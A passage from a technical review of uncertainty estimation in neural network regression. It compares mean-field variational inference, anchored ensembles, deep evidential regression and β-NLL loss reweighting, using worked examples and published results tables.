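The formula describes the exact posterior, whereas mean-field inference approximates it by treating the weights as independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approximation can make the predictive variance too large in linear regression.

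Suppose a data set has two inputs that are always equal, the squares of each sum to 5, and s² and k are both 1. The squared distances of the data from the origin then sum to 10 along the diagonal and 0 perpendicular to it. At a distance of 1 from the origin, the exact model variance is 0.091 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. Mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 1/(5 + 1), or 0.167, so the model variance is 0.167 in both directions, and a user can't use it to tell a familiar input from an unfamiliar one at the same distance. This variance is nearly twice the exact value along the diagonal, where the training data lie, and a sixth of the exact value in the perpendicular direction, where there are none.

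Odgers and colleagues prove that, with a prior of equal width in every direction, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. The gap grows with the number of weights. With 1,024 equal inputs and the same total of 10, the mean-field variance along the data would be 0.99, almost the prior variance of 1. In their experiment with 1,024 inputs, the predictive distribution was nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

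This helps explain why practitioners often get better results from a "cold" posterior, which raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. In the Gaussian case, this multiplies every model variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. In tests on standard regression data with 500 fixed features, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for test points similar to the training data but higher for shifted points, often above 1, so no single temperature can suit both.

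Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on the same sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the network with layers of 512 units had much wider intervals around the data than the one with layers of 16. The same approximation may partly explain why predicted uncertainty correlated only weakly with error (0.04 to 0.32) in Xiong and colleagues' variational networks on the compressed volumes.

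### Width, depth and the method of inference

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that samples weights from the posterior itself and would be exact given unlimited time. They used 500 noisy points from the curve sin(10x)x² and networks with either one layer of 20 to 2,000 units or one to six layers of 20 units each.

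The mean-field networks with 1,000 and 2,000 sigmoid units failed to learn the curve and returned to the prior, as the theory for very wide networks predicts. Those with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, did not fail this way. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made more accurate predictions at every width, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow. Adding layers mostly helped the mean-field networks but not the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took 15 to 30 times longer to train with six layers than with one.

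Sheinkman and Wade then trained on the middle of the range and tested on the two ends. The intervals from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo covered almost none of the true values. For ReLU networks with 200 units, neither method showed the expected increase in uncertainty outside the training range. That increase is the main way model variance tracks error. Averaging ten mean-field networks from different starting points improved both the predictions and the intervals, and took less than a third as long as one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

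These results don't show that the exact posterior is overconfident. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the sampler failed to explore all the plausible weights. Their prior on the noise may also have contributed. As printed, it is a half-Gaussian with a scale of 0.001, while the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the code used this prior, the estimated standard deviation would drop to about 0.07. The model variance is roughly proportional to the noise variance when data are plentiful, so the spread of the sampled curves would be less than a third of what it should be.

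### The noise variance sets the scale

In *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks*, Monemi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of s² matters. They used the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how much riboflavin a bacterium produces, with 56 training samples and 15 test samples in each of ten random splits. They compared a Bayesian network with a fixed s² to one that learned a distribution for s² along with the weights.

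| Inputs and noise variance | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 principal components, fixed | 1.40 | 80% | 2.82 |
| 10 principal components, learned | 0.79 | 98% | 4.50 |
| All genes, fixed | 0.36 | 72% | 1.34 |
| All genes, learned | 0.31 | 100% | 3.84 |

The learned variances were too large, although Monemi and colleagues count the higher coverage as a success. If the intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side, their widths imply a ZMS of about 0.6 for the principal components and 0.3 for all the genes. The ZMS for the fixed variances was about 3 in both cases. The comparison also depends on the fixed values, which Monemi and colleagues chose by trial and error. A single s² for the whole data set mostly changes the size of the variances and can do little to improve their order.

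The temperature of a cold posterior has a similar role. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) point out in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* that in Gaussian regression the temperature multiplies both the noise variance and the prior variance. They fit the temperature and the weights together by maximum likelihood, which in this case amounts to estimating the noise variance. This worked about as well as a grid search and took a fraction of the computation.

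Tuning the temperature may also make no difference. For classical statistical models with moderate amounts of data, *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that reweighting the likelihood has no meaningful effect on the width or calibration of the predictions. This is presumably because the model variance is already small compared with the noise. The proof does not cover neural networks.

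### Ensembles anchored to the prior

In 2020, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to get an approximate posterior from an ordinary ensemble. Weight decay pulls every member's weights towards zero, which tends to make the members alike. In an anchored ensemble, each member j instead has its own target θ_anc,j, drawn once from the prior, and its loss is

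$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_{ij})^2+\frac{s^2k}{N}\lVert\theta_j-\theta_{\text{anc},j}\rVert^2$$

Ensemble members agree on weights that the data determine. If the data don't constrain a weight, each member keeps its random value for it, so the spread across members equals the prior's spread.

Pearce and colleagues showed analytically that this method generally underestimates the posterior variance. In the one-weight example, the variance across members is k/(10 + k)². With k = 1, this is 0.008, one eleventh of the exact posterior variance of 0.091. With k = 10, it is 0.025, half the exact value of 0.050. Strengthening the prior from k = 1 to k = 10 therefore widens the spread across members, although it narrows the exact posterior.

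The underestimate disappears for weights that the data do not constrain at all, and for weights that are perfectly correlated, so that a change in one can exactly offset a change in another. Pearce and colleagues argue that both conditions hold to some extent in neural networks, which have many redundant weights. Drawing the anchors from the right wider distribution would correct the variance, but finding that distribution requires knowing how tightly the data constrain each weight.

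The flaw may matter less for ranking than it appears from the numbers. The method shrinks the variance most where data are plentiful, so it exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar directions, a contrast that mean-field inference blurs.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles on the same atoms

*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares variational networks with ensembles of five networks at predicting the energies of atomic structures. One data set contains 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, and the other, QM7, contains 7,165 small organic molecules. For titanium dioxide, the models were trained on both energies and forces, once with all 6,330 training structures and once with 1,265, and tested on the same 781 structures each time.

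All the networks had two hidden layers of 15 units. One variational method was mean-field. The other, called radial, makes the sizes of the random changes in different weights depend on each other. The ensemble members minimised ordinary prediction error. Farris and colleagues trained every model five times, and the table shows the averages. Their calibration error is the typical gap between the intervals' stated and actual coverage. The figures in brackets are the NLL that a constant variance of the right size would give for the same root mean square error.

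| Data | Method | Error (meV/atom) | NLL (constant variance) | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, full | Mean-field | 39 | −2.9 (−1.8) | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| | Radial | 38 | −2.2 (−1.9) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | Ensemble | 9 | −4.2 (−3.3) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Titanium dioxide, reduced | Mean-field | 259 | −0.5 (0.1) | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| | Radial | 466 | 58 (0.7) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
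| | Ensemble | 291 | −3.3 (0.2) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| QM7 | Mean-field | 13.3 | −1.7 (−2.9) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 13.0 | 1.5 (−2.9) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| | Ensemble | 15.2 | −4.3 (−2.8) | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The ensemble had the best NLL on all three data sets. On the full titanium dioxide data, its advantage came from more accurate predictions. Its variances improved on a constant variance by 0.9, and the mean-field network's by 1.1. Their rank correlations, 0.30 and 0.34, were also too close to tell apart, since each varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between runs. On the other two data sets, the ensemble's errors were no smaller than the mean-field network's, but its variances were clearly better. On QM7, both variational networks did worse than a constant variance would have.

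A model can have a low calibration error despite a few very large errors, because a measure based on coverage counts each one as a single missed interval, however large it is. On the reduced data, the radial network had the best calibration error in the table, 0.05, but by far the worst NLL, 58, which corresponds to a ZMS of roughly 120. Its predicted standard deviations averaged 45 meV per atom, while a few enormous errors raised its root mean square error to 466 meV per atom.

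Some of the differences came from training on forces. When Farris and colleagues trained on energies alone, using the full data, all the methods, including the radial network, had rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.35. With the reduced data, the ensemble reached 0.55 and the variational networks 0.33 to 0.44. The ensemble's advantage in ranking appeared mainly when data were scarce, which is when model variance matters most.

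The variational networks had fewer extreme force errors on the reduced data, with root mean square errors of 1.4 to 1.7 eV/Å against 2.6 for the ensemble. Farris and colleagues attribute this to the prior. Training one variational network on the full data took about as long as training the whole ensemble, but prediction took over 20 times longer because it needed 20 samples of the weights.

This comparison cannot isolate the prior's effect on the variances, because an automatic search chose the prior's width separately for each model, along with the learning rate, the noise level and other settings. Cheng and colleagues compared four families of prior with very different tails in image classification. The choice of family made little difference, while the inference method and the temperature made a large one, and the mean-field methods generally did worst. The study kept each prior's settings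 fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of the prior's width, which k controls in the linear example.

### Letting the errors into the model variance

A Bayesian network's model variance can respond to the errors if the noise variance differs between inputs. In the linear formula, each training point then counts in proportion to 1/s²(x), so points that the model fits badly constrain the weights less, and the model is less certain near them. In the example with two directions and k = 1, if the points that determine the first weight had a noise variance of 25 instead of 1, the model variance at (5, 0) would rise from 0.25 to 5.

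Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, train such a model in stages:

1. Train a network for the mean alone, with a constant variance.
2. Freeze the mean and train a second network to predict its squared errors. The output is the noise variance.
3. Freeze the noise variance and train a Bayesian network, starting from the mean network. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1.
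4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved mean. One repeat was enough on every data set.

Step 2 treats the squared errors as draws from a gamma distribution and learns its shape and rate. If the shape were fixed at ½, this loss would be the same as the Gaussian NLL for a fixed mean, so any benefit must come from learning the shape. On simulated measurements of deforming materials, where the true noise was known, the gamma loss gave more accurate noise variances than β-NLL or the natural parameters of Immer and colleagues did. The step still learns from training errors, so overfitting remains a risk.

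They compared training in stages with training the mean and variance together, using four methods of inference on eight standard data sets. Training in stages gave the better test log-likelihood in 24 of the 32 comparisons, tied in two and was worse in six. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

| Data | Mean-field, together | Mean-field, in stages | Ensemble, together | Ensemble, in stages |
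|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −140.6 | −3.11 | −3.01 | −2.88 |
| Energy | −40.2 | −1.26 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| Power | −68.8 | −2.82 | −2.78 | −2.75 |
| Yacht | −174.5 | −1.80 | −0.92 | −1.13 |

Mean-field inference failed badly when everything was learned at once, but training in stages fixed this. Staged training made only small differences to the ensembles, improving some results and worsening others.

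Yi and Bessa also tested the model variance on its own, using the deforming materials. With 50 training sequences, training in stages lowered its calibration error from 0.176 to 0.135. With 1,000 sequences, the errors were 0.020 and 0.022, so the method mattered most when data were scarce. They did not measure rank correlation, so whether the variances' new dependence on the errors improves their order remains untested.

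Smaller variances can also be a disadvantage when the test data change. In a task of predicting a chair's angle from an image, using weights sampled during training, training in stages rather than all at once raised the log-likelihood from −2.84 to −0.14 on ordinary test images but lowered it from −4.7 to −46.6 on one shifted test set. The model trained all at once had apparently learned variances large enough to cover the bigger errors on the shifted set. In the staged ensembles, the model variance grew on shifted images, but so did the noise variance, which should stay the same if it measures only noise.

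## Penalties on claimed evidence in single-pass networks

A Bayesian network needs many passes with different weights to produce a spread of predictions, but an evidential network needs only one, because simple formulas give both the noise variance and the model variance from its four outputs. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that most later work on regression builds on.

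A mean-variance network gives one mean and one variance for each input. An evidential network describes a whole distribution of possible means and variances:

$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Here Γ⁻¹ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. The output γ is the prediction. The outputs ν and α act like counts of observations, ν for the mean and α for the variance, and β sets the scale. The two variances are

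$$\text{noise variance}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{model variance}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

If ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the noise variance is 4 and the model variance is 1, as if the prediction were the average of four observations, each with a noise variance of 4.

The training data contain only y, never μ or σ². Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for y, centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of

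$$w^2=\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}$$

The main part of the loss is the NLL of this distribution.

### The evidence penalty

With the likelihood alone, the networks were overconfident. Earlier work on classification had dealt with this by pulling wrong predictions towards a distribution with zero evidence, but in regression the Kullback–Leibler divergence from such a distribution is undefined. Allowing a tiny amount of evidence made the results extremely sensitive to the amount. Amini and colleagues instead multiply the absolute error by the evidence:

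$$\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

Suppose two points both have ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, so the evidence is 11, and their errors are 0.1 and 2. Before multiplying by λ, the penalties are 1.1 and 22. The penalty pushes ν down 20 times as hard at the second point. If ν falls from 4 to 1 at that point while α and β stay the same, its model variance rises from 1 to 4, while the variance at the first point hardly changes.

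On a toy cubic curve, the uncertainty outside the training range fell to zero as λ decreased, and a large λ inflated it. A value of 0.01 worked well there, while the experiment on estimating depth from photographs used 0.1. In the depth experiment, the evidential network had a calibration error of 0.033, against 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its NLL was lower than that of published ensembles on seven of nine standard data sets and very slightly higher on the other two.

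### What the data leave open

The likelihood depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. For the second point above, this is 10. Other pairs of values give the same result:

| ν | β | Noise variance | Model variance | Total variance | Penalty at an error of 2, before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
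| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 | 6.04 |

All four rows give the same distribution for y, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Only the penalty does, and it is lower for smaller ν unless the error is zero. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, made this objection, and *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) describes the same degeneracy.

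The noise variance makes up ν/(1 + ν) of the total variance. If training reached the lowest loss, this share would shrink to zero and all the uncertainty would count as model variance, even for data that were pure noise. A good NLL is no evidence against this, because NLL tests only the total.

Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the cubic curve, with noise of standard deviation 3. The noise output peaked at about 0.7, the width w was close to 3, and α was about 2. Together, these values imply a ν of only about 0.03, which means that nearly all of the noise was counted as model variance.

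### Why the ranking can still be useful

The model variance equals the total variance divided by 1 + ν. When ν is small everywhere, the two are almost equal and rank points in nearly the same order. The data constrain the total variance, although the penalty also affects it through α. An evidential network can therefore rank errors about as well as a mean-variance network, even though the split between its two variances means very little.

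Training also stops before ν reaches zero. In the cubic example, large errors early in training pushed ν down quickly, but it fell more slowly as the predictions improved. The final ν mostly reflected how slowly the network had learned each region. Meinert and colleagues conclude that "only relative changes are conclusive" for the model variance. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) draws a harsher conclusion from their work, that the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

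They also repeated the depth experiment and found that removing pixels by model variance gave almost the same results as removing them by w, whereas 1/√ν, which isolates the evidence, was less helpful. This fits the explanation that the useful ranking comes from the total variance.

The uncertainties from the evidential networks for metal complexes and atomic forces described earlier also ranked the errors well but were the wrong size. Values of ν close to zero could explain why the uncertainties for atomic forces spanned eight orders of magnitude.

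The separate variances did badly in a more direct test. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on 312 tasks with real inputs and artificial targets, which let them calculate the true noise and model uncertainty. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods at ranking points by these two quantities. Its two variances had a rank correlation of 0.57 with each other, compared with 0.42 between the true noise and posterior variances. The two variances from a tree-based method, apparently built on the same four-parameter distribution, ranked the points identically (a correlation of 1.00).

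Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and used each method's model variance to pick out red ones. The evidential network had a ROC-AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while an ordinary ensemble reached 0.97. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the evidential network came fourth with 0.57, but no method scored above 0.67. These results are a reason not to rely on the evidential network's model variance to detect unfamiliar inputs.

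### Replies and repairs

A reviewer of the original paper had already objected that the penalty mixes noise with model uncertainty, because noisy points have large errors even when the model is right. Amini and colleagues responded by testing a penalty that used a standardised error, and found that it separated the two uncertainties on a curve with extra noise in the middle.

Meinert and colleagues propose much the same change, dividing the error by the width w. They tested a loss of this kind on data whose noise variance was 100 times larger on one side of a narrow pulse than on the other. With the original penalty, the noise contributed to the model uncertainty on the noisy side. The new loss made the model uncertainty roughly symmetrical. *DeepUQ* (2024) also divides the error by the width.

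This deals with the mixing but doesn't supply the missing information. Every row of the table above has the same w, so the penalty still decreases as ν decreases. Determining the split requires either an assumption or another measurement.

*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, sets ν = 2α and drops the evidence penalty, which had made the results significantly worse. Fixing ν this way gives a unique answer, but because α is above 1, at least two thirds of the variance is always attributed to noise, however little the model has learned.

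For CT scans, *PEEL* (2026) adds an estimate of the noise variance from simulations of the imaging process. The likelihood determines α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so β and ν can then be calculated. In the example, a simulated noise variance of 4 would give β = 8 and ν = 4. The method depends on the simulation, though, and if the simulated noise variance exceeded the total variance of 5, no valid ν would exist.

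A very small ν can also harm the predictions. With β fixed, the total variance becomes huge, and the likelihood then barely pulls the prediction towards the data. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a further penalty for this reason. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ConfEviSurrogate*, use it in networks that predict the result of a whole simulation from its settings, and give the formula as

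$$\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\text{noise variance}+\text{model variance}}$$

ZMS is the mean of this ratio. The ratio restores the gradient that corrects bad predictions, but it contains only the total variance, so it does not determine how that variance is split either.

### Correlation penalties on stored volumes

In *REV-INR*, published in January 2026, Saklani and colleagues replace the t-distribution's likelihood with several other terms. Their network learns from squared error alone for the first half of its training, up to 300 epochs in all. The loss for the second half is

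$$\text{MSE}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{evidence}}+\lambda_2\bigl[1-r(\text{model variance},\text{error})\bigr]+\lambda_3\bigl[1-r(\text{noise variance},\text{gradient})\bigr]$$

where r is Pearson's correlation and the gradient measures how steeply the stored values change at each point. The evidence term pulls the four outputs towards a target distribution, which has low uncertainty where the prediction is accurate, and includes Amini and colleagues' penalty with a weight of 0.1. These terms do determine the split between the variances, but the designers' choices determine it, not the likelihood.

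The six volumes range from 8 to 512 MB. The comparison models are a dropout network and a version of the multi-decoder ensemble, both nearly the same size as the evidential network. All correlations below are between model variance and error.

| Volume | PSNR, evidential | PSNR, dropout | PSNR, multi-decoder | Correlation, evidential | Evidential without correlation terms | Correlation, dropout | Correlation, multi-decoder |
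|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teardrop | 78.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Hurricane | 47.2 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Combustion | 45.6 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 0.69 | not reported | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Foot | 43.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Vortex | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 0.85 | not reported | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Heptane | 46.9 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

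The evidential network had the best accuracy and the highest correlation on every volume. Its correlation of 0.85 on the vortex data is above the limit of 0.80 for random Gaussian errors, but that limit does not apply to the fixed errors of a stored volume.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the correlation terms rather than evidential learning. Without these terms but with the evidence penalty still in place, the correlation fell almost to zero on three of the four volumes tested, below that of the dropout network. Saklani and colleagues removed both terms together, so the separate effect of each is unknown, and they did not report the accuracy without them.

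They also built both comparison models themselves. Their dropout network had no term rewarding correlation with error, and their multi-decoder model lacked the original's feature grid. A fairer test would add the same correlation term to the dropout network.

*REV-INR* omits an even more useful comparison, the correlation between prediction error and the variance outputs of the two rival networks. Both outputs are trained with the Gaussian NLL, and this kind of output had the highest correlation with error on four of Xiong and colleagues' five volumes. The results therefore don't show whether the evidential network beats a simple variance output.

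The noise variance needs even more caution, because the penalty trains this output to be high where the stored values change quickly. Saklani and colleagues test it against the variance of the data in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 points and get correlations from 0.52 to 0.89. In a smoothly changing field, that local variance is a quarter of the squared gradient, so the test mostly shows that the penalty worked. A more independent test compares the noise variance with the error from shrinking and re-enlarging the volume. Those correlations range from 0.35 to 0.73, and the dropout network does better on the vortex data, with 0.46 against 0.35.

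The model variance was poorly sized, with an NLL between −2.9 and −1.0. A constant variance of the right size would have done better on all six volumes, whether the data were scaled from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. On the teardrop data scaled from 0 to 1, the constant variance would have given an NLL of about −7.6, compared with the network's −1.0.

Multiplying all the variances by the same factor, or adding the same constant to them, does not change the penalty on model variance. If the "error" in the penalty is the absolute error, the penalty also favours variances that grow too slowly with error. Where typical errors are four times larger, the variance should be 16 times larger, but the penalty favours one only four times larger. Rescaling all the variances by a single factor after training would not fix this.

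The variances still helped recover a thin connection in the surface on the teardrop data. The evidential network's predictions alone broke the connection, but it reappeared when the model variance was used to calculate where the surface might pass. The multi-decoder network also recovered it, but with too much spread, and the dropout network did not.

Training the evidential network took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as training the dropout network. Rebuilding the foot volume then took 3.7 seconds instead of 997.

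### An evidential network that obeys an equation

Tan, Wang and McBeth (2025), in *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, change the evidence penalty itself. A physics-informed network learns to fit measurements and satisfy a differential equation at the same time. Here it also has to find an unknown coefficient in the equation. The original penalty does not contain β, so they multiply it by a divergence from a weak reference distribution:

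$$|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)\left[\alpha\log\frac{\beta_r}{\beta}+\log\Gamma(\alpha)+0.577(\alpha-1)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_r}-1\right]$$

The reference scale β_r should have the same order of magnitude as the largest target value, and is 1 in the experiments. The bracket grows without limit as β approaches zero, which prevents ν and β from shrinking together as they could in the earlier table.

The split is now determined, but it depends largely on β_r. With α = 3 and a total variance of 5, as before, and β_r = 1, the penalty is lowest at a ν of about 0.4, where 29% of the variance counts as noise. Reducing β_r to 0.1 lowers this share to about 3%.

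The tests used one equation with one input and another with two, each with 200 noisy measurements. They compared the network with an evidential network using the original penalty, a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and an ensemble of 20 networks. All three alternatives used the equation in training. Coverage is the fraction of points where the exact solution lay inside the 95% interval.

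| | New penalty | Original penalty | Bayesian network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input: rank correlation with error | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One input: rank correlation with added noise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One input: coverage | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Two inputs: rank correlation with error | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two inputs: rank correlation with added noise | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
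| Two inputs: coverage | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The differences of 0.1 in the correlation with error are very weak evidence. Errors along a smooth curve are closely related, so hundreds of test points may contain no more information than ten independent ones. With only ten independent points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. The results are also rounded to one decimal place, and there is no sign of repeated runs.

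The weak correlation between the ensemble's spread and the noise is also unsurprising, since its members apparently had no variance output and their spread measures only model variance. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the evidential intervals include noise variance, but Tan and colleagues compare them with the exact solution, which has no noise. Intervals of the right size for noisy measurements should cover the exact solution more than 95% of the time, so coverage of 0.96 is not clear evidence of good calibration.

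The largest gap in correlation between predicted uncertainty and error is on the equation with two inputs, where the correlation was 0.7 for the evidential network and 0.1 for the Bayesian one. But the Bayesian network's average error there was about 0.006, compared with 0.02 for the evidential network, so a user who only wanted the solution would have been better off with the Bayesian network.

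## What a reliable variance costs in reconstruction accuracy

On the equation with two inputs, the network with the better uncertainties had the less accurate solution. Learning a variance often costs accuracy, and for the Gaussian NLL the cause is visible in the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the predicted mean μ is μ − y, so two points whose predictions are both off by 1 have gradients of equal size. The NLL divides this gradient by the predicted variance, so if the variances are 0.1 and 10, the sizes become 10 and 0.1.

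This weighting is right when the variances measure real noise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with noise variances of 0.1 and 10. The plain average of their readings has an error variance of 2.5, while an average weighted by 1/σ² has one of 0.099. Sluijterman and colleagues show that weighting by the inverse of the true noise variance also lowers the squared error of the predicted mean, for linear models and, more generally, for large samples.

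A variance output measures noise and misfit together. If the variance at a point equals the squared residual r², the loss gradient with respect to the mean has magnitude 1/|r|, so a point with an error of 0.1 has a gradient 100 times as large as one with an error of 10. As a result, the network keeps improving where it already does well. An inflated variance is also slow to shrink. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to σ² as (σ² − r²)/2σ⁴. For a residual of 1, this is −45 at a variance of 0.1 but only 0.045 at a variance of 10.

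Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, followed this process on the sine curve that Sluijterman and colleagues later reproduced. Training with squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, while training with the NLL had not reached it after 10 million. Under the NLL, the network first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the remaining error. Errors above and below the line balanced, so updates barely moved the mean away from it. Once the network began to fit one end of the curve, the predicted variance there shrank and the points there dominated training. Points in the unfitted part ended up with about a hundredth of the influence they would have under equal weighting.

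The true curve still has the lowest loss, so the failure comes from the route that training takes.

### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues multiply the loss at each point by a power of its variance. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The slope for the mean becomes

$$(\mu-y)\,(\sigma^2)^{\beta-1}$$

β-NLL equals the ordinary NLL at β = 0, and at β = 1 it gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At β = 0.5, the two points with variances of 0.1 and 10 have weights of 3.2 and 0.32 in the mean's gradient, a ratio of 10 instead of 100. The value of β-NLL is a poor measure of model quality, so the ordinary NLL is better for monitoring.

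The table gives the root mean square error, with the log-likelihood in brackets (higher is better), for five of their tasks.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 (8.0) | 0.0064 (9.3) | 0.0074 (6.6) | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 (18.7) | 0.00096 (24.7) | 0.00102 (21.3) | 0.00103 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.237 (2,116) | 0.151 (2,220) | 0.152 (1,706) | not reported |
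| Clothing images | 0.170 (1,940) | 0.125 (1,639) | 0.138 (1,142) | not reported |
| Depth from photographs | 0.3854 (−4.5) | 0.3789 (−7.5) | 0.3845 (−5.1) | 0.3776 |

On the first three tasks, β = 0.5 beat the other two settings on both error and log-likelihood, so the ordinary NLL (β = 0) lost accuracy without improving the log-likelihood. On the clothing images, β = 0.5 cut the error by a quarter but lowered the log-likelihood, so someone who cares most about the predictive distribution might prefer β = 0. On the depth task, the most accurate setting had the worst log-likelihood.

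On the sliding object, the model trained with the ordinary NLL fitted the easy points very closely but neglected a group of difficult ones, giving them a high variance. These were the moments of physical interaction, which mattered most for the task.

Reweighting did not always recover the accuracy of training with squared error. On the yacht data, the error was 1.22 with β = 0, 2.35 with β = 0.5 and 2.08 with β = 1, compared with 0.78 for squared error. Even at β = 1, the variance can affect the mean through any layers the two outputs share.

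*Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) shows that weighting by the full variance is equivalent, up to constants, to a natural-gradient step, which adjusts each update to the scale of the predicted distribution. This supports the view that β-NLL helps mainly by improving optimisation. The method is still used, for example to train time-series forecasts with β = 0.5 in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026).

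### Keeping the variance out of the shared layers

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023) completely remove the variance's influence on the mean. They train the mean and the shared layers on squared error. They train the variance output on the NLL, but block its gradients from reaching the shared layers or the mean.

Both changes are necessary. On the yacht data, with targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the error was 0.135 with only the squared-error slope restored, 0.454 with only the variance gradients blocked, and 0.0226 with both changes, the same error as a network with no variance output.

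That equality is a theorem. If a network with a variance output and one without it start from the same weights and see the same batches, every update to the layers that produce the mean is identical, and so are the predictions. The guarantee has limits:

- It compares the model with the same network minus its variance output. In a fixed storage budget, a squared-error network could use that space for the mean.
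- It rules out better predictions as well as worse ones, so the mean cannot gain from down-weighting noisy points. On one set of measurements of how strongly a molecular tool called CRISPR-Cas13 reduces gene expression, β-NLL with β = 0.5 reached an error of 0.286, against 0.294 for squared error.
- It requires the same training procedure. Stopping at the best NLL, or limiting the total size of the gradient across all weights, would let the variance affect the mean again.
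- It does not cover the quality of the variance.

The next table gives the error and log-likelihood on five of the eleven standard data sets that Stirn and colleagues tested. The bracketed squared-error figures are what a constant variance of the right size would give.

| Data | Squared error | NLL | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Stirn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.265 (−0.09) | 0.315 (−2.24) | 0.269 (−59.8) | 0.263 (−22.2) | 0.265 (−2.81) |
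| Energy | 0.160 (1.52) | 0.193 (3.39) | 0.182 (3.90) | 0.168 (3.29) | 0.160 (3.35) |
| Naval propulsion | 0.0247 (5.26) | 0.533 (3.23) | 0.159 (1.85) | 0.0262 (6.60) | 0.0247 (6.63) |
| Power | 0.220 (0.10) | 0.227 (0.01) | 0.224 (0.05) | 0.223 (−53.2) | 0.220 (0.09) |
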